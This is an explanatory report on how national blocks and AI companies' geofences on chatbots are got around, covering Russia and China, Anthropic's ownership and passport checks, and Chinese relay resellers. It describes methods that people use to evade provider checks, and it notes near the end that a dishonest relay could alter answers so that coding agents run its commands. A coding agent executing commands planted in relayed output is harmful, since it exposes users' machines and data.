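# How national controls are bypassed through AI services delivered from abroad

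## What a state can and cannot control when the service runs elsewhere

Most of the widely used AI services run in a few countries and serve people in many more. When a person in Nairobi types a question into ChatGPT, which belongs to the San Francisco company OpenAI, the text goes over the internet to a data centre abroad, and text comes back. No goods cross a border, and if the account is free, the only Kenyan business that has to take part is the internet provider.

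National controls on technology depend mostly on territory. A government can license exports, order local internet providers to block a website, or fine a business that has an office in the country. When the user, the company and the computers are in three different countries, each of these powers applies to only some of them, and people can often get around the control through the others.

The limits take two main forms. A *network block* is a limit that internet providers inside a country apply on the state's order. A *geofence* is a limit that the AI company itself sets on where people may use its service or who may use it.

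In 2026, Russian users seem to have faced both refusal by the provider and a block inside Russia. OpenAI does not list Russia among the countries it supports, and its servers used to reject connections from Russian addresses, according to androidinsider.ru's *Что стало с приложением ChatGPT на Android после блокировки в России* (2026). From 6 September, connections began to fail at an earlier stage. Staff of Comss, a technology site, tried to reach chatgpt.com from five points in Russia. The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026) reports that every attempt failed during the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection, before any request had reached OpenAI. Other OpenAI addresses still worked. BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reported that the Russian communications regulator had not confirmed a block and that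 access returned within hours. The failure may have been a trial run or a mistake. An ordinary fault would be unlikely to affect one OpenAI address from all five points while leaving others working.

A Russian network block and an OpenAI geofence both leave the user with an app that does not work, but only the Russian state can lift the block, while OpenAI can lift the geofence unless its own government requires it. Where a connection fails does not show who wanted it to fail. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) points out that a website's server may refuse visitors to comply with economic sanctions imposed by the server's own country. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) also covers refusals that a website chooses itself, with no third party involved. OpenAI appears to have made such a choice in July 2024. China had long blocked the ChatGPT app, but developers there could still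 use OpenAI's API, the interface for building its models into other products. OpenAI then cut off that access too, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* found no US or Chinese government action that had forced it to.

### One request, step by step

Take a person in one country who uses a chatbot from a company in another, running on chips in a third.

The request first passes through the user's internet provider, unless the user connects by satellite. The provider needs a local licence and works under local law, so the state can order it to block a site. It can give a false answer when the device looks up the site's numerical address, drop traffic to that address, or interrupt the connection while it is being set up. Encryption hides what the user is asking, so the provider cannot block only certain kinds of question. Many websites can share a numerical address, and the Open Observatory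 of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, warns that blocking the address blocks all of them.

A phone user also needs the app, which normally comes from Apple or Google. Both are American companies, so they have to follow US law, and in each national store they must also follow local law. Removing an app from a store does little by itself. Jones (2026), in *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try*, considers what would happen if the messaging app Signal left the British stores. Android users could still install it from elsewhere. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a computer in another place, could get them past a block on Signal's website or connections. These workarounds might not help if Signal itself stopped serving people in Britain. The same is true of a chatbot whose model stays on the company's servers,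 because the app is useless without the company's consent.

Payment controls apply only to paid accounts. The user's bank can refuse a charge under the law of the user's country, and the card network and the firm that collects payments for the AI company can refuse it under the laws of their home countries.

The AI company's account system comes next, and this is usually where a geofence operates. The company sees the connection, the registration details and the content of the request, and it can block one user without affecting others. It acts under the law of its home state. The user's state may also have rules for the company but may not be able to enforce them. If the account belongs to a relay, a server that pools accounts and resells access, the company sees the relay instead of the user.

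Finally, the request reaches the chips. The state where they are located has authority over the building and whoever runs it. The owner is often a separate cloud company with its own policy. OpenAI did not support Hong Kong, but when it tightened its limits in 2024, Microsoft announced that customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*.

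### The signals behind a geofence

An AI company cannot observe where a user is. It infers this from what people reveal when they connect, register and pay.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The network from which the connection arrives | Where the person is, if a VPN or relay stands in between |
| Phone number | That someone could receive a text message on a number from that country | Where the phone is now, and whose it is |
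| Payment card | That a bank in that country issued the card | Where the holder lives now, and who uses the account |
| Billing address | What the customer entered, perhaps matched against bank records | Whether anyone is there |
| Company ownership | Who controls a business customer | Where its staff work |
| Identity document | The holder's identity and usually nationality | Where the holder is, and who uses the account afterwards |

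Even an internet address is not fully reliable evidence of location, because a company has to use a database to match it to a country. *Faulty Measurement Detection and Anonymous Credentials at OONI* (2026) notes that such a database can be out of date, so the country it gives is sometimes wrong.

A company may also check something other than what its rule requires. Anthropic, the American maker of the chatbot Claude, admits only people who are physically in a supported location. At sign-up, it asks for a phone number from such a location, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*. It rejects internet-based numbers and allows at most three accounts per number, which makes accounts harder to collect in bulk. But people can take their phone numbers to other countries. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China can generally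 keep ChatGPT accounts with a combination of VPNs, foreign phone numbers and international payment methods. The signals are then consistent with one another but indicate the wrong country for the user.

Identity documents are harder to borrow than phone numbers. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check, so far for a few uses, in which an individual shows a government photo identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. The selfie ties the document to a living person, which a phone number doesn't, but it doesn't show where that person is. In October 2026 a Russian developer living abroad said on an internet forum that he had lost access to Claude because of his passport, as BFM.ru reported in *Разработчику запретили пользоваться нейронкой Claude из-за того, что у него российский паспорт* (2026).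 This is only his account, but if it is right, the document led the company to exclude someone whom a rule about location would have let in. Similarly, a registration number identifies a company without showing who owns it.

A geofence makes errors in both directions. Emigrants, students and business travellers routinely have a card from one country, a phone number from another and an internet address in a third, so a strict company will turn some of them away, while a lax one will let in people it means to exclude. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that researchers used ChatGPT more in countries where OpenAI prohibits it, which include China, Russia and Iran, than in countries where it is allowed. That result predates the tightening of July 2024, and it concerns scientists, who have more foreign contacts than most people. It still suggests that a geofence based on easily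 borrowed signals kept out few of the people who were determined to get in.

### Making rules and enforcing them

Sovereignty includes the power to regulate conduct and the power to enforce those rules, as GCSP's *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2024) sets out, and international law treats the two very differently. A state may make rules for what its citizens do abroad and for foreign conduct that threatens its security. Under the effects principle, it may also, within limits, regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. A chatbot company that handles the personal data of a country's residents can therefore come under that country's law even if it has no office there.

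A state can normally enforce its laws only on its own territory. Its officials may not search an office, seize a server or arrest a manager in another state without that state's consent. The standard authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The case arose after a French steamer and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. The court held that Turkey had broken no rule of international law by prosecuting the French officer of the watch for what he had done aboard the French ship. Turkey was able to try him because his ship had gone on to Constantinople, where the police arrested him.

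An AI company may never come within reach in this way, so what a state can still do depends on what it can find within its borders. If the company has staff, an office, a bank account or paying customers there, the state can fine it and collect. Some laws also require a foreign company to appoint a legal representative who can receive orders. If the company has nothing in the country, the state can turn to local intermediaries such as internet providers, app stores and banks. They will usually obey, but they can only take blunt measures, and most of the users who lose the service have done nothing wrong. The remaining option is to ask the company's home state for help, for example by passing on a production order for a user's data. The home state can compel the company, but it has to agree first, and it may not want to hamper one of its own exporters.

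A government that wants to keep its own companies' AI away from foreigners has the opposite problem. The United States can give orders directly to OpenAI or Anthropic but has little power over an internet provider or reseller in China, so its control depends largely on how well the companies know who their customers are.

### Where governments block AI services

Much of the public evidence on network blocks comes from volunteers who run OONI's free app on their own connections. For each website, the app looks up the IP address, connects, completes the handshake and requests the page. A control computer on an uncensored network does the same, and software compares the two results. OONI counts a site as "confirmed blocked" only if the internet provider serves a recognisable block page or gives a false IP address that OONI associates with censorship. Any other mismatch is an "anomaly", which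 may be a block but may also come from an unstable connection, an unreliable server or a website that shows different pages in different countries. Anomalies matter more than they used to because, according to OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship*, governments increasingly interfere with the handshake, which gives the user a generic connection error instead of a block page.

Voidly, which sells monitoring services and makes a VPN, used OONI's data to study censorship of AI services. Its *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) covers 3,604 results from 74 countries between 12 and 25 April 2026, for Claude, Google's Gemini and three OpenAI addresses. The report flagged 233 of these results, from 23 countries.

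A country's presence on the list of 23 does not mean that its government blocks AI. The list includes Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Canada has 29 flagged results in Voidly's country table, compared with Pakistan's 10. Nine countries are listed because of a single flagged result each. Voidly classed 50 results as blocking and the rest as weaker interference. Of those 50, 41 came from China and the other nine were isolated results in seven countries. Only China met Voidly's test for a hard block, which requires every test in a sample of ten or more to fail. Every test of ChatGPT and Gemini failed there, but no test of Claude did.

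The results for Russia are harder to interpret. Between 3.8% and 8.1% of tests went wrong there, across all five addresses. Voidly attributed this to filtering by internet providers, but ordinary faults could also produce rates that low. In a later note on its false positives, Voidly (2026) says that a 5% rate of confirmed blocks is noise in the Netherlands but a real block in China. Voidly's counts of state blocking are also uncertain. Its *AI is blocked two ways* (2026) first gave 4 cases, corrected that to about 20 and then put the figures under review.

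The finding on China has better support, because a study two years earlier backs it with a different method. Berger and Shavitt (2024), in *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, queried more than 850,000 DNS resolvers, the servers that translate a site's name into its numerical address, about a sample of 61 AI-related sites. In mainland China, 97% of answers for ChatGPT were wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot resolved normally. In Russia they found no nationwide block, though some networks blocked one or both of two sites. They found no significant blocking in any other country. The method detects only false addresses, so it would have missed a broken handshake like the one in Russia in September 2026.

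Neither method can map geofences. If OpenAI or Anthropic refuses a user at registration, the lookup, connection and handshake have already succeeded, so the test records the site as accessible. Claude got a perfect score in China, for example, even though Anthropic does not offer it there. Similarly, Berger and Shavitt found that only 0.2% of resolvers in Hong Kong blocked ChatGPT, although OpenAI did not support the territory. Some geofences do leave a trace, as when a web server returns the status code 451, "Unavailable for Legal Reasons". *ICLab* (2019), which describes a platform for measuring censorship, recorded 23 websites doing so. In an OONI test, a special page for visitors from one country can show up as an anomaly, and a careless reader may then blame the state for a company's decision.

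Researchers have to find geofences by reading the companies' own lists of supported countries. Surfshark, a VPN seller, did this for the most popular chatbots of January 2026, and used Apple's App Store where a company published no list. These lists show which countries a company intends to serve, but not how many people in other countries have an account anyway.

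## Anthropic's regional rules, from location to ownership and identity

Anthropic's geofence started as a list of places where its services were available. When the company extended its Claude 2 chatbot to 95 countries in 2023, VentureBeat pointed out that Canada was still missing, and Austria and Belgium were missing too, so the early list doesn't seem to have been aimed at hostile states. All three countries now appear in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, while China and Russia remain excluded because Anthropic hasn't added them. *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also names Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen as unlisted.

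Anthropic's commercial terms include its Supported Regions Policy, so a business that uses Claude from an unsupported location such as Moscow breaches its contract with Anthropic, whatever Russian or American law requires.

A Chinese company can get around a rule based only on location by registering a subsidiary in Singapore and putting staff there, because the subsidiary can truthfully pass every location check. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, described a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get around controls and obtain US technology. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic extended its rule to such firms. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered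 in such regions.

Anthropic based this on what governments can compel companies to do, and did not accuse any particular firm of misconduct. It argued that Chinese authorities can require a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such demands are hard to resist even if the company has an office abroad or its staff would prefer to refuse. Claude could then be used to help build military or intelligence applications. Anthropic also argued that firms from these regions could train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, and then compete with American and allied companies.

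Ownership is harder to check than location. An Irish company's registration may list a shareholder in Singapore, and finding out who owns that shareholder takes another search in another country. In July 2026, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* relayed allegations that the payments company Ant Financial and TikTok's developer, ByteDance, had still reached Claude through routes including overseas subsidiaries, VPNs and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic depends on what Microsoft knows about customers who buy through Azure. Anthropic replied that it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

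### The policy in force since 12 November 2026

In November 2026 Russian media reported a new ban. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) presented the rule on corporate control as the key change. According to the article, the restrictions covered Claude's apps, the API, and models bought through cloud platforms and resellers.

Very little of this was new. The ownership rule was 14 months old, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had described most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the supported-regions page dated 12 May with the November version and found the lists identical.

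According to Meduza's summary, Anthropic applies three tests: where a person is, where a company is registered, and who controls the company. A Canadian visiting Moscow fails on location. A programmer in Berlin who works for a Moscow company is in a supported country but fails on registration, because the ban on the company also covers its employees abroad. A Berlin company with a majority shareholder in Moscow fails on control.

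The control test is difficult to apply to emigrants. Meduza's summary refers to people or organisations "from" unsupported regions. If a Russian who has emigrated to Berlin fully owns a small German company, that company may use Claude if "from" refers to residence, but not if it refers to citizenship. In its September 2025 announcement, Anthropic had mentioned only corporate owners, so the question did not arise.

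### What US law requires and what Anthropic chose

US sanctions would force Anthropic to turn some of these customers away even if it had no regional policy. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers embargoes on whole territories, such as Iran, Cuba and North Korea, where American companies generally may not supply services without a licence. It also lists people and companies whose property it has blocked, and Americans may not do business with them in any country.

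The Treasury applies a "50 percent rule" so that a blocked company cannot carry on through its subsidiaries. If one or more blocked persons together own 50% or more of a company, directly or indirectly, that company is also blocked, even if it is not on any list itself. The rule depends only on ownership, so a blocked person who dominates a company's board but owns a third of its shares does not trigger it.

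The law therefore requires Anthropic to refuse a majority-owned foreign subsidiary of Sberbank, the Russian state bank that the United States blocked in 2022. Anthropic also refuses a bakery in Moscow or a private software firm in Shanghai, though the law imposes no general duty to do so. Russia is a partial exception, because in 2024 the Treasury banned IT consultancy and cloud services for certain business software there, but that measure did not name chatbots.

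Anthropic's S-1, the filing in which it had to set out its risks before its stock market listing, supports the view that its China rule is mostly a choice. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises a warning in the filing that future executive orders, laws or regulations could restrict the company from serving customers linked to China. It would be odd to list this as a future risk if the law already required a general ban. The US order of June 2026 to keep foreigners off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied only to those two models.

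OpenAI works under the same sanctions law as Anthropic but supports a different set of countries. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* includes Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, none of which is on Anthropic's list. OpenAI publishes no separate list of unsupported countries, so, as with Anthropic, any country missing from the list is unsupported. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts for using its services, or offering access to them, outside the listed places. This rule restricts where access takes place but doesn't limit who may own a customer in, for example, Singapore. OpenAI has instead tightened control over intermediaries. From 20 November 2026, services that give users direct access to its models need its approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

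The law is least clear for Iran. In September 2022, as the Iranian government was restricting the internet during mass protests, the Treasury issued General License D-2. It lets American companies supply Iranians with services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet". Its examples include instant messaging, email, social media, video conferencing, e-learning platforms and automated translation. The Treasury did not mention AI chatbots, and ChatGPT came out two months later.

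There is a decent argument that the licence covers chatbots anyway. Its examples are not exhaustive, and they include automated translation, whose users deal with software much as chatbot users do. But the licence lists "chat" beside instant messaging, which suggests conversation between people, and a chatbot that writes code or analyses a spreadsheet has little to do with communication. A cautious company would ask the Treasury for guidance or a specific licence. It could also refuse to serve Iranians, because the licence permits American companies to serve them but does not require it.

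The table applies these rules to some typical cases.

| Would-be user | US sanctions | Anthropic's written rules | OpenAI's country list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student in Tehran | Barred, unless the licence covers chatbots | Barred | Barred |
| Student in Kabul | No general bar | Barred | Allowed |
| Private company in Shanghai | No general bar | Barred | Barred |
| That company's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore | No general bar | Barred | Allowed |
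| Singapore subsidiary of a blocked Russian bank, which owns exactly half | Barred | Depends on who controls it | Allowed by the list, but illegal |
| Russian citizen living in New Zealand | No general bar | Allowed | Allowed |

### Counting ownership through a chain

If a Chinese parent company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, and that firm owns 60% of a firm in Ireland, whether the Irish firm may use Claude depends on how one calculates the parent's indirect stake.

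One method is to multiply the shares along the chain. The parent's interest in the Irish firm is then 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%, which is less than half. The other method follows majority control one step at a time. The parent owns a majority of the Singapore firm, so that firm's entire 60% stake in the Irish firm counts as the parent's, and the Irish firm is barred.

Multiplying the ownership stakes gives the parent's share of the Irish firm's profits, while following them step by step shows whether the parent controls the firm. With a majority stake in the Singapore company, the parent can normally choose that company's directors, and they can use the company's own majority stake in the Irish firm to choose the directors there.

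The Treasury's published guidance settles how indirect ownership counts for sanctions. If a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then B is blocked, even though multiplying the two stakes gives only 25%.

The words "directly or indirectly" in Anthropic's September 2025 text show that ownership through a chain of companies counts, but the text gives no method for calculating it, and neither Meduza nor Kommersant reports one in the November rules. The context favours assessing each link in the chain separately, because Anthropic gives the 50% threshold as one instance of a wider bar on companies controlled from an unsupported region. The Irish firm is probably barred, and its lawyers would be unwise to rely on the 36% figure.

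Multiplying ownership stakes can be stricter than following control. Suppose the Chinese parent owns 45% of the Irish firm directly and 40% of a Dutch firm, which holds another 20% of the Irish one. Multiplication gives 45% + (0.40 × 20%) = 53%, which is over the threshold. Under the control method, the Dutch firm's stake doesn't count because the parent has no majority in that firm, so the total is 45%, which is below the threshold.

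Two smaller questions are also open. If a Chinese and a German company each own half of a joint venture, the Chinese side does not own *more* than 50%, so only the broader language on control could exclude the venture. The Treasury's threshold, by contrast, is 50% *or* more. If three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20% of a start-up, they own 60% together, but none of them controls it. The Treasury adds up the holdings of separate blocked owners, and Anthropic may do the same, since it wrote of ownership by "companies", in the plural.

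### Accounts closed after a passport check

Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Using Claude from an unsupported area or reselling it without authorisation can lead to a check. A Singapore resident who opens Claude on a trip to Hong Kong, which Anthropic does not support, therefore breaks the location rule and may have to show a passport.

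In October, users began to complain that Anthropic had banned their accounts because of their passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) gathered posts from Reddit, X and Telegram. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who used Claude for work, wrote that Anthropic blocked him without explanation immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport. It had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. Another user could only export his data, and his appeal failed.

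Reports from holders of Chinese passports are less consistent. EconoTimes describes one subscriber who passed the review with a Chinese passport but later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, then faced a second review on 12 November and lost the account. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports.

Meduza found no restriction by nationality or citizenship in Anthropic's regional policy. The claim that Anthropic closes accounts because of a passport is only an inference from what users have posted. The company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its article on 29 October, and by 12 November it had released no totals for checks or closures.

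A filter by nationality would explain why the blocks came straight after the upload, but not why the Chinese passports passed, unless Anthropic treats Russia and China differently. Anthropic may instead take a passport as evidence of where someone lives, and require a residence permit from another country to outweigh it. This fits Meduza's report that the bans hit people outside Russia who had no such permit. In that case, the man in New Zealand lost his account because Anthropic either gave his visa no weight or never asked for it.

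The passport may also not have been decisive. Anthropic may have checked these users because it already suspected them, for example because they had connected through a VPN. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" and said that staff had reviewed them. People who lose an account also have more reason to post about it than people who pass the check. Residence seems to explain the reports as a whole best, but this remains uncertain without figures on how many holders of each passport passed and failed.

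The letter to the user in Georgia did not say which rule he had broken. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company suspend or end access on suspicion of a violation alone. Such a user cannot tell whether to appeal with a residence permit, proof of employment or an explanation of why he used a VPN. If the account from New Zealand is accurate, someone in a supported country lost a tool he paid for and worked with, and had no way of knowing what to correct.

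### Revenue and objections

In September 2025, an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would reduce the company's revenue by an amount in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic's S-1 gives a larger figure for 2026, estimating that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported. The estimate covers all kinds of violation, so the regional share could be most of it or very little. It also counts revenue that Anthropic received before it acted against the accounts, not revenue that it gave up. The company expected the share to shrink after it expanded its detection systems in August and September, but warned that some customers would return through new accounts. The filing also mentions a reduction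 of about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which came from new model prices and contractual discounts rather than enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

Kommersant wrote that Anthropic had linked the stricter rules to its listing and to a need to stop taking revenue from customers who broke the regional policy. Neither Meduza nor EconoTimes reports such a statement. The motive is plausible, since investors would want to know how much revenue Anthropic could lose, but it cannot explain a rule that Anthropic adopted more than a year before the listing.

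One objection to the ownership rule is that it excludes companies for what a government might someday make them do. It treats a Chinese-owned games studio in Dublin, with Irish staff and no military customers, the same as a weapons contractor. Anthropic's best reply is that it cannot tell in advance which owners will come under pressure, and that the studio's managers may not be free to refuse. This argument is reasonable for companies whose owners have to obey Chinese law, but much weaker for an emigrant with a personal account, who may have no employer or property in the country that issued their passport. So even if the security case for the ownership rule is sound, it does little to justify closing accounts like the one in New Zealand.

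The rule may also add only limited security. The allegations about Ant and ByteDance suggest that large companies with subsidiaries in many countries could still get access, while a small firm that answers honestly about its owners loses it at once. A firm in Singapore that Anthropic rejects because of its Chinese parent can still open an account with OpenAI under OpenAI's country list. Anthropic can deny that firm its own model, but the military and commercial risks it described in 2025 largely remain while a competitor sells a comparable one.

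## The resale market for Claude and ChatGPT in China

A Chinese developer can buy access to Claude without a VPN or a foreign bank card. Resellers advertise it openly and take payment in yuan. Six of about 30 tenants in one office building in Beijing's Haidian district resell access, according to *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a column based on reporting by The Information, an American technology outlet. Resellers send each customer's request through a relay abroad, which forwards it from an account in a supported country, so the request may pass all of Anthropic's or OpenAI's checks.

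### Who sells what to whom

According to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), the trade has several layers, and few people work in more than one or two of them. Account suppliers open accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit, or buy quota that other customers have not used. Other firms sell them the foreign phone numbers they need for registration. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who hijack AI accounts and resell the access, which can leave the owner with the bill. Willison (2026), a software developer, lists stolen credit cards and companies' unprotected customer-service chatbots as other sources.

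Identity brokers get customers past checks that require more than a phone number, such as Anthropic's document and selfie check. Some create fake credentials, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Qian also reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete the check in person. Her evidence is informal conversations and desk research, so it is hard to say how common this is. Iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya had already sold for under $30 on the black market for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identifies its users by their eyes. People who sell scans of their faces can't control what else the buyer does with them, and may be blamed if someone opens a fraudulent bank account in their name.

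The relay operator spreads customers' requests over a pool of accounts and replaces any that the AI company closes. Customers usually pay through WeChat or Alipay, though Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) finds that cryptocurrency is also used in the market.

Retail shops resell access to people who don't want to deal with a relay themselves. Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* looked at the shops on Taobao, the country's largest online marketplace, in spring 2025. The most popular seller of Claude had more than 50,000 transactions. Many buyers were computing students, and some wrote in their reviews that Claude had helped them pass courses. Many sellers had previously made a living topping up game accounts at a discount. ChatGPT was harder to find than Claude because the Chinese government had explicitly banned it, and for a while sellers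 listed it as a book. By 2026 the relays' customers also included professors, hobbyists, companies that used the models for internal work, and developers who built them into their own products.

The Chinese state could damage this trade more easily than Anthropic can, since the shops, payment services and customers are all in China. Most relays also break Chinese law, because they neither register nor pass the security assessment required of AI services. But Qian thinks the government has little interest in keeping its developers away from better models, and that a relay runs a serious risk only once it gets big. The United States has more interest in stopping the trade but less ability to act against resellers in China. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) argues that Washington has the tools to go after the resellers. It would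 still need to find something to seize, or someone to arrest, outside China.

### How a relay can charge a tenth of the official price

AI companies bill their API customers by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Relays typically charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for tokens that the AI company sells for a dollar.

Much of this discount comes from the AI companies' own pricing. OpenAI and Anthropic sell monthly subscriptions at a flat price, and a subscriber who uses the whole allowance gets far more than the same money would buy through the API. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a Chinese customer of the relays estimates that a $200 Claude subscription yields around $4,000 worth of tokens, and an OpenAI subscription more than $5,000. Most subscribers probably leave much of their allowance unused, but a relay tries to use all of it by dividing one subscription among many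 customers.

On these figures, a relay that charges a tenth of the official price takes in $400 from a $200 subscription, as long as it sells the whole allowance and the account survives the month. If Anthropic closes the account after a week, the relay has sold only tokens worth about $1,000 at the official price, and would have needed to charge 20% of that to recover the subscription fee. Closing accounts quickly should therefore push prices up, unless operators can get accounts for almost nothing through free trials or stolen cards.

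The relay can also make money at the customer's expense by passing requests to a cheaper model and labeling the answers as Claude's, and by keeping the conversations and selling them. Chinese developers call the whole business model "one fish, three meals".

Cheap Claude may also be taking business from Chinese AI companies, even though Anthropic refuses to sell it in China. According to the same customer, the most reputable relays charged $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $4.20 and was struggling to compete.

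### Team Cymru's count of relays

Team Cymru, an American company that tracks internet threats, has tried to measure the relays from outside. Markovic (2026), writing for the news site Help Net Security, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that the number later grew to more than 80,000. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them, so no provider could do much on its own by removing the ones it hosted.

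These totals could be too low or too high. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related programs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a different family of software behind 11 of the 17 resellers it identified, so Team Cymru may have missed a large part of the market. But the totals could also overstate the number of businesses, because the software is free, some developers run a relay only for themselves, and one operator can have many. The later total may also count a relay twice if its address changed.

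Team Cymru then looked at the traffic of one cluster of 304 relays in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to these relays. Over eight days in late August, they uploaded about 14 terabytes, or roughly 440 megabytes per address per day, and downloaded more than 7 terabytes. Someone typing questions sends a few kilobytes at a time, so probably either software was sending long documents, code or images for most of this traffic, or many people were sharing an address.

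Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. That much outgoing data could come from large-scale automated querying, but the researchers did not see the prompts or answers and could not confirm that anyone was distilling Claude.

I would not read much into the ratio, because ordinary programming work produces similar ratios.

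A coding program usually resends the whole conversation at every step, along with the files it has read, because the model does not retain earlier requests. Suppose a session starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 tokens, half of them written by the model. Over 100 steps, the program sends almost 6 million tokens and receives 50,000, a ratio of 119 to 1. The ratio would be lower in bytes, because answers tend to arrive in small pieces with formatting around each one. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper but doesn't change the ratio much, since the program normally still has to send it.

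Distillation can produce almost any ratio of text sent to text received. A laboratory that collects long answers to short questions receives more than it sends. One trying to copy Claude's programming skill produces traffic like a programmer's, and one that has Claude grade another model's answers sends long texts and receives short grades. A ratio of 58 to 1 makes it unlikely that collecting long answers is the main activity, but it can't distinguish the other kinds of distillation from ordinary use.

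The 17 relays may not be typical either. The ratio was only about 2 to 1 between the customers and the whole cluster. If the figures cover the same days, the 81 gigabytes were less than 1% of what the customers had uploaded. The rest may have gone to other AI companies, to cloud platforms that offer Claude, to further relays or to cheaper models.

### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, set out to test what resellers deliver. They started with papers from two leading AI conferences of 2024, searched the published code for the addresses of unofficial resellers, then looked for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 resellers and 187 research papers that relied on them. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had gone out of business by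 the time the researchers wrote up their results.

In-depth tests of three resellers between September and December 2025 compared eight models from each with the official versions, for a total of 24 combinations of reseller and model. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and did not include Claude.

The largest drop was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of medical exam questions. It got 83.82% right through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues also ran a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models. The test identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the drop doesn't show that resellers swap models, although Qian cites it as evidence that they do. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut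 back to save money.

Matches to other models' fingerprints are better evidence of swapping. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, one reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like a small free model from Alibaba. When the researchers tested models whose identity they knew, the false alarm rate was only 3%, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches.

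The test seems less reliable at identifying which model the reseller used instead. At two resellers, the test matched the model sold as GPT-5 to a much smaller Chinese model, yet it scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Such a small model seems unlikely to do so well, so the resellers may have used another strong model or switched between several.

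Higher prices did not predict smaller losses in accuracy, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. One reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash but apparently supplied the newer 2.5 version.

The study covered only three resellers and no Claude models, so it doesn't show how often the relays that sell Claude cheat their customers. Buyers still have reason to worry, and Chinese developers rate relays in forums and run automated tests on them. People who never bought anything are also affected, because a reader of one of the 187 papers cannot be sure that the model named in it produced the results.

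### What the relay operator can read

The customer's connection to the relay and the relay's connection to the AI company are usually encrypted, but the relay itself handles the text unencrypted, so its operator can read and store every prompt and answer. With a coding program, the text may include a company's source code, passwords left in a file, and records about the company's customers. The operator could also change the answers. Because many coding programs run the commands that a model suggests, a dishonest operator might be able to run its own commands on the customer's computer.

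In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned developers about privacy breaches and illicit data trading through relays (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

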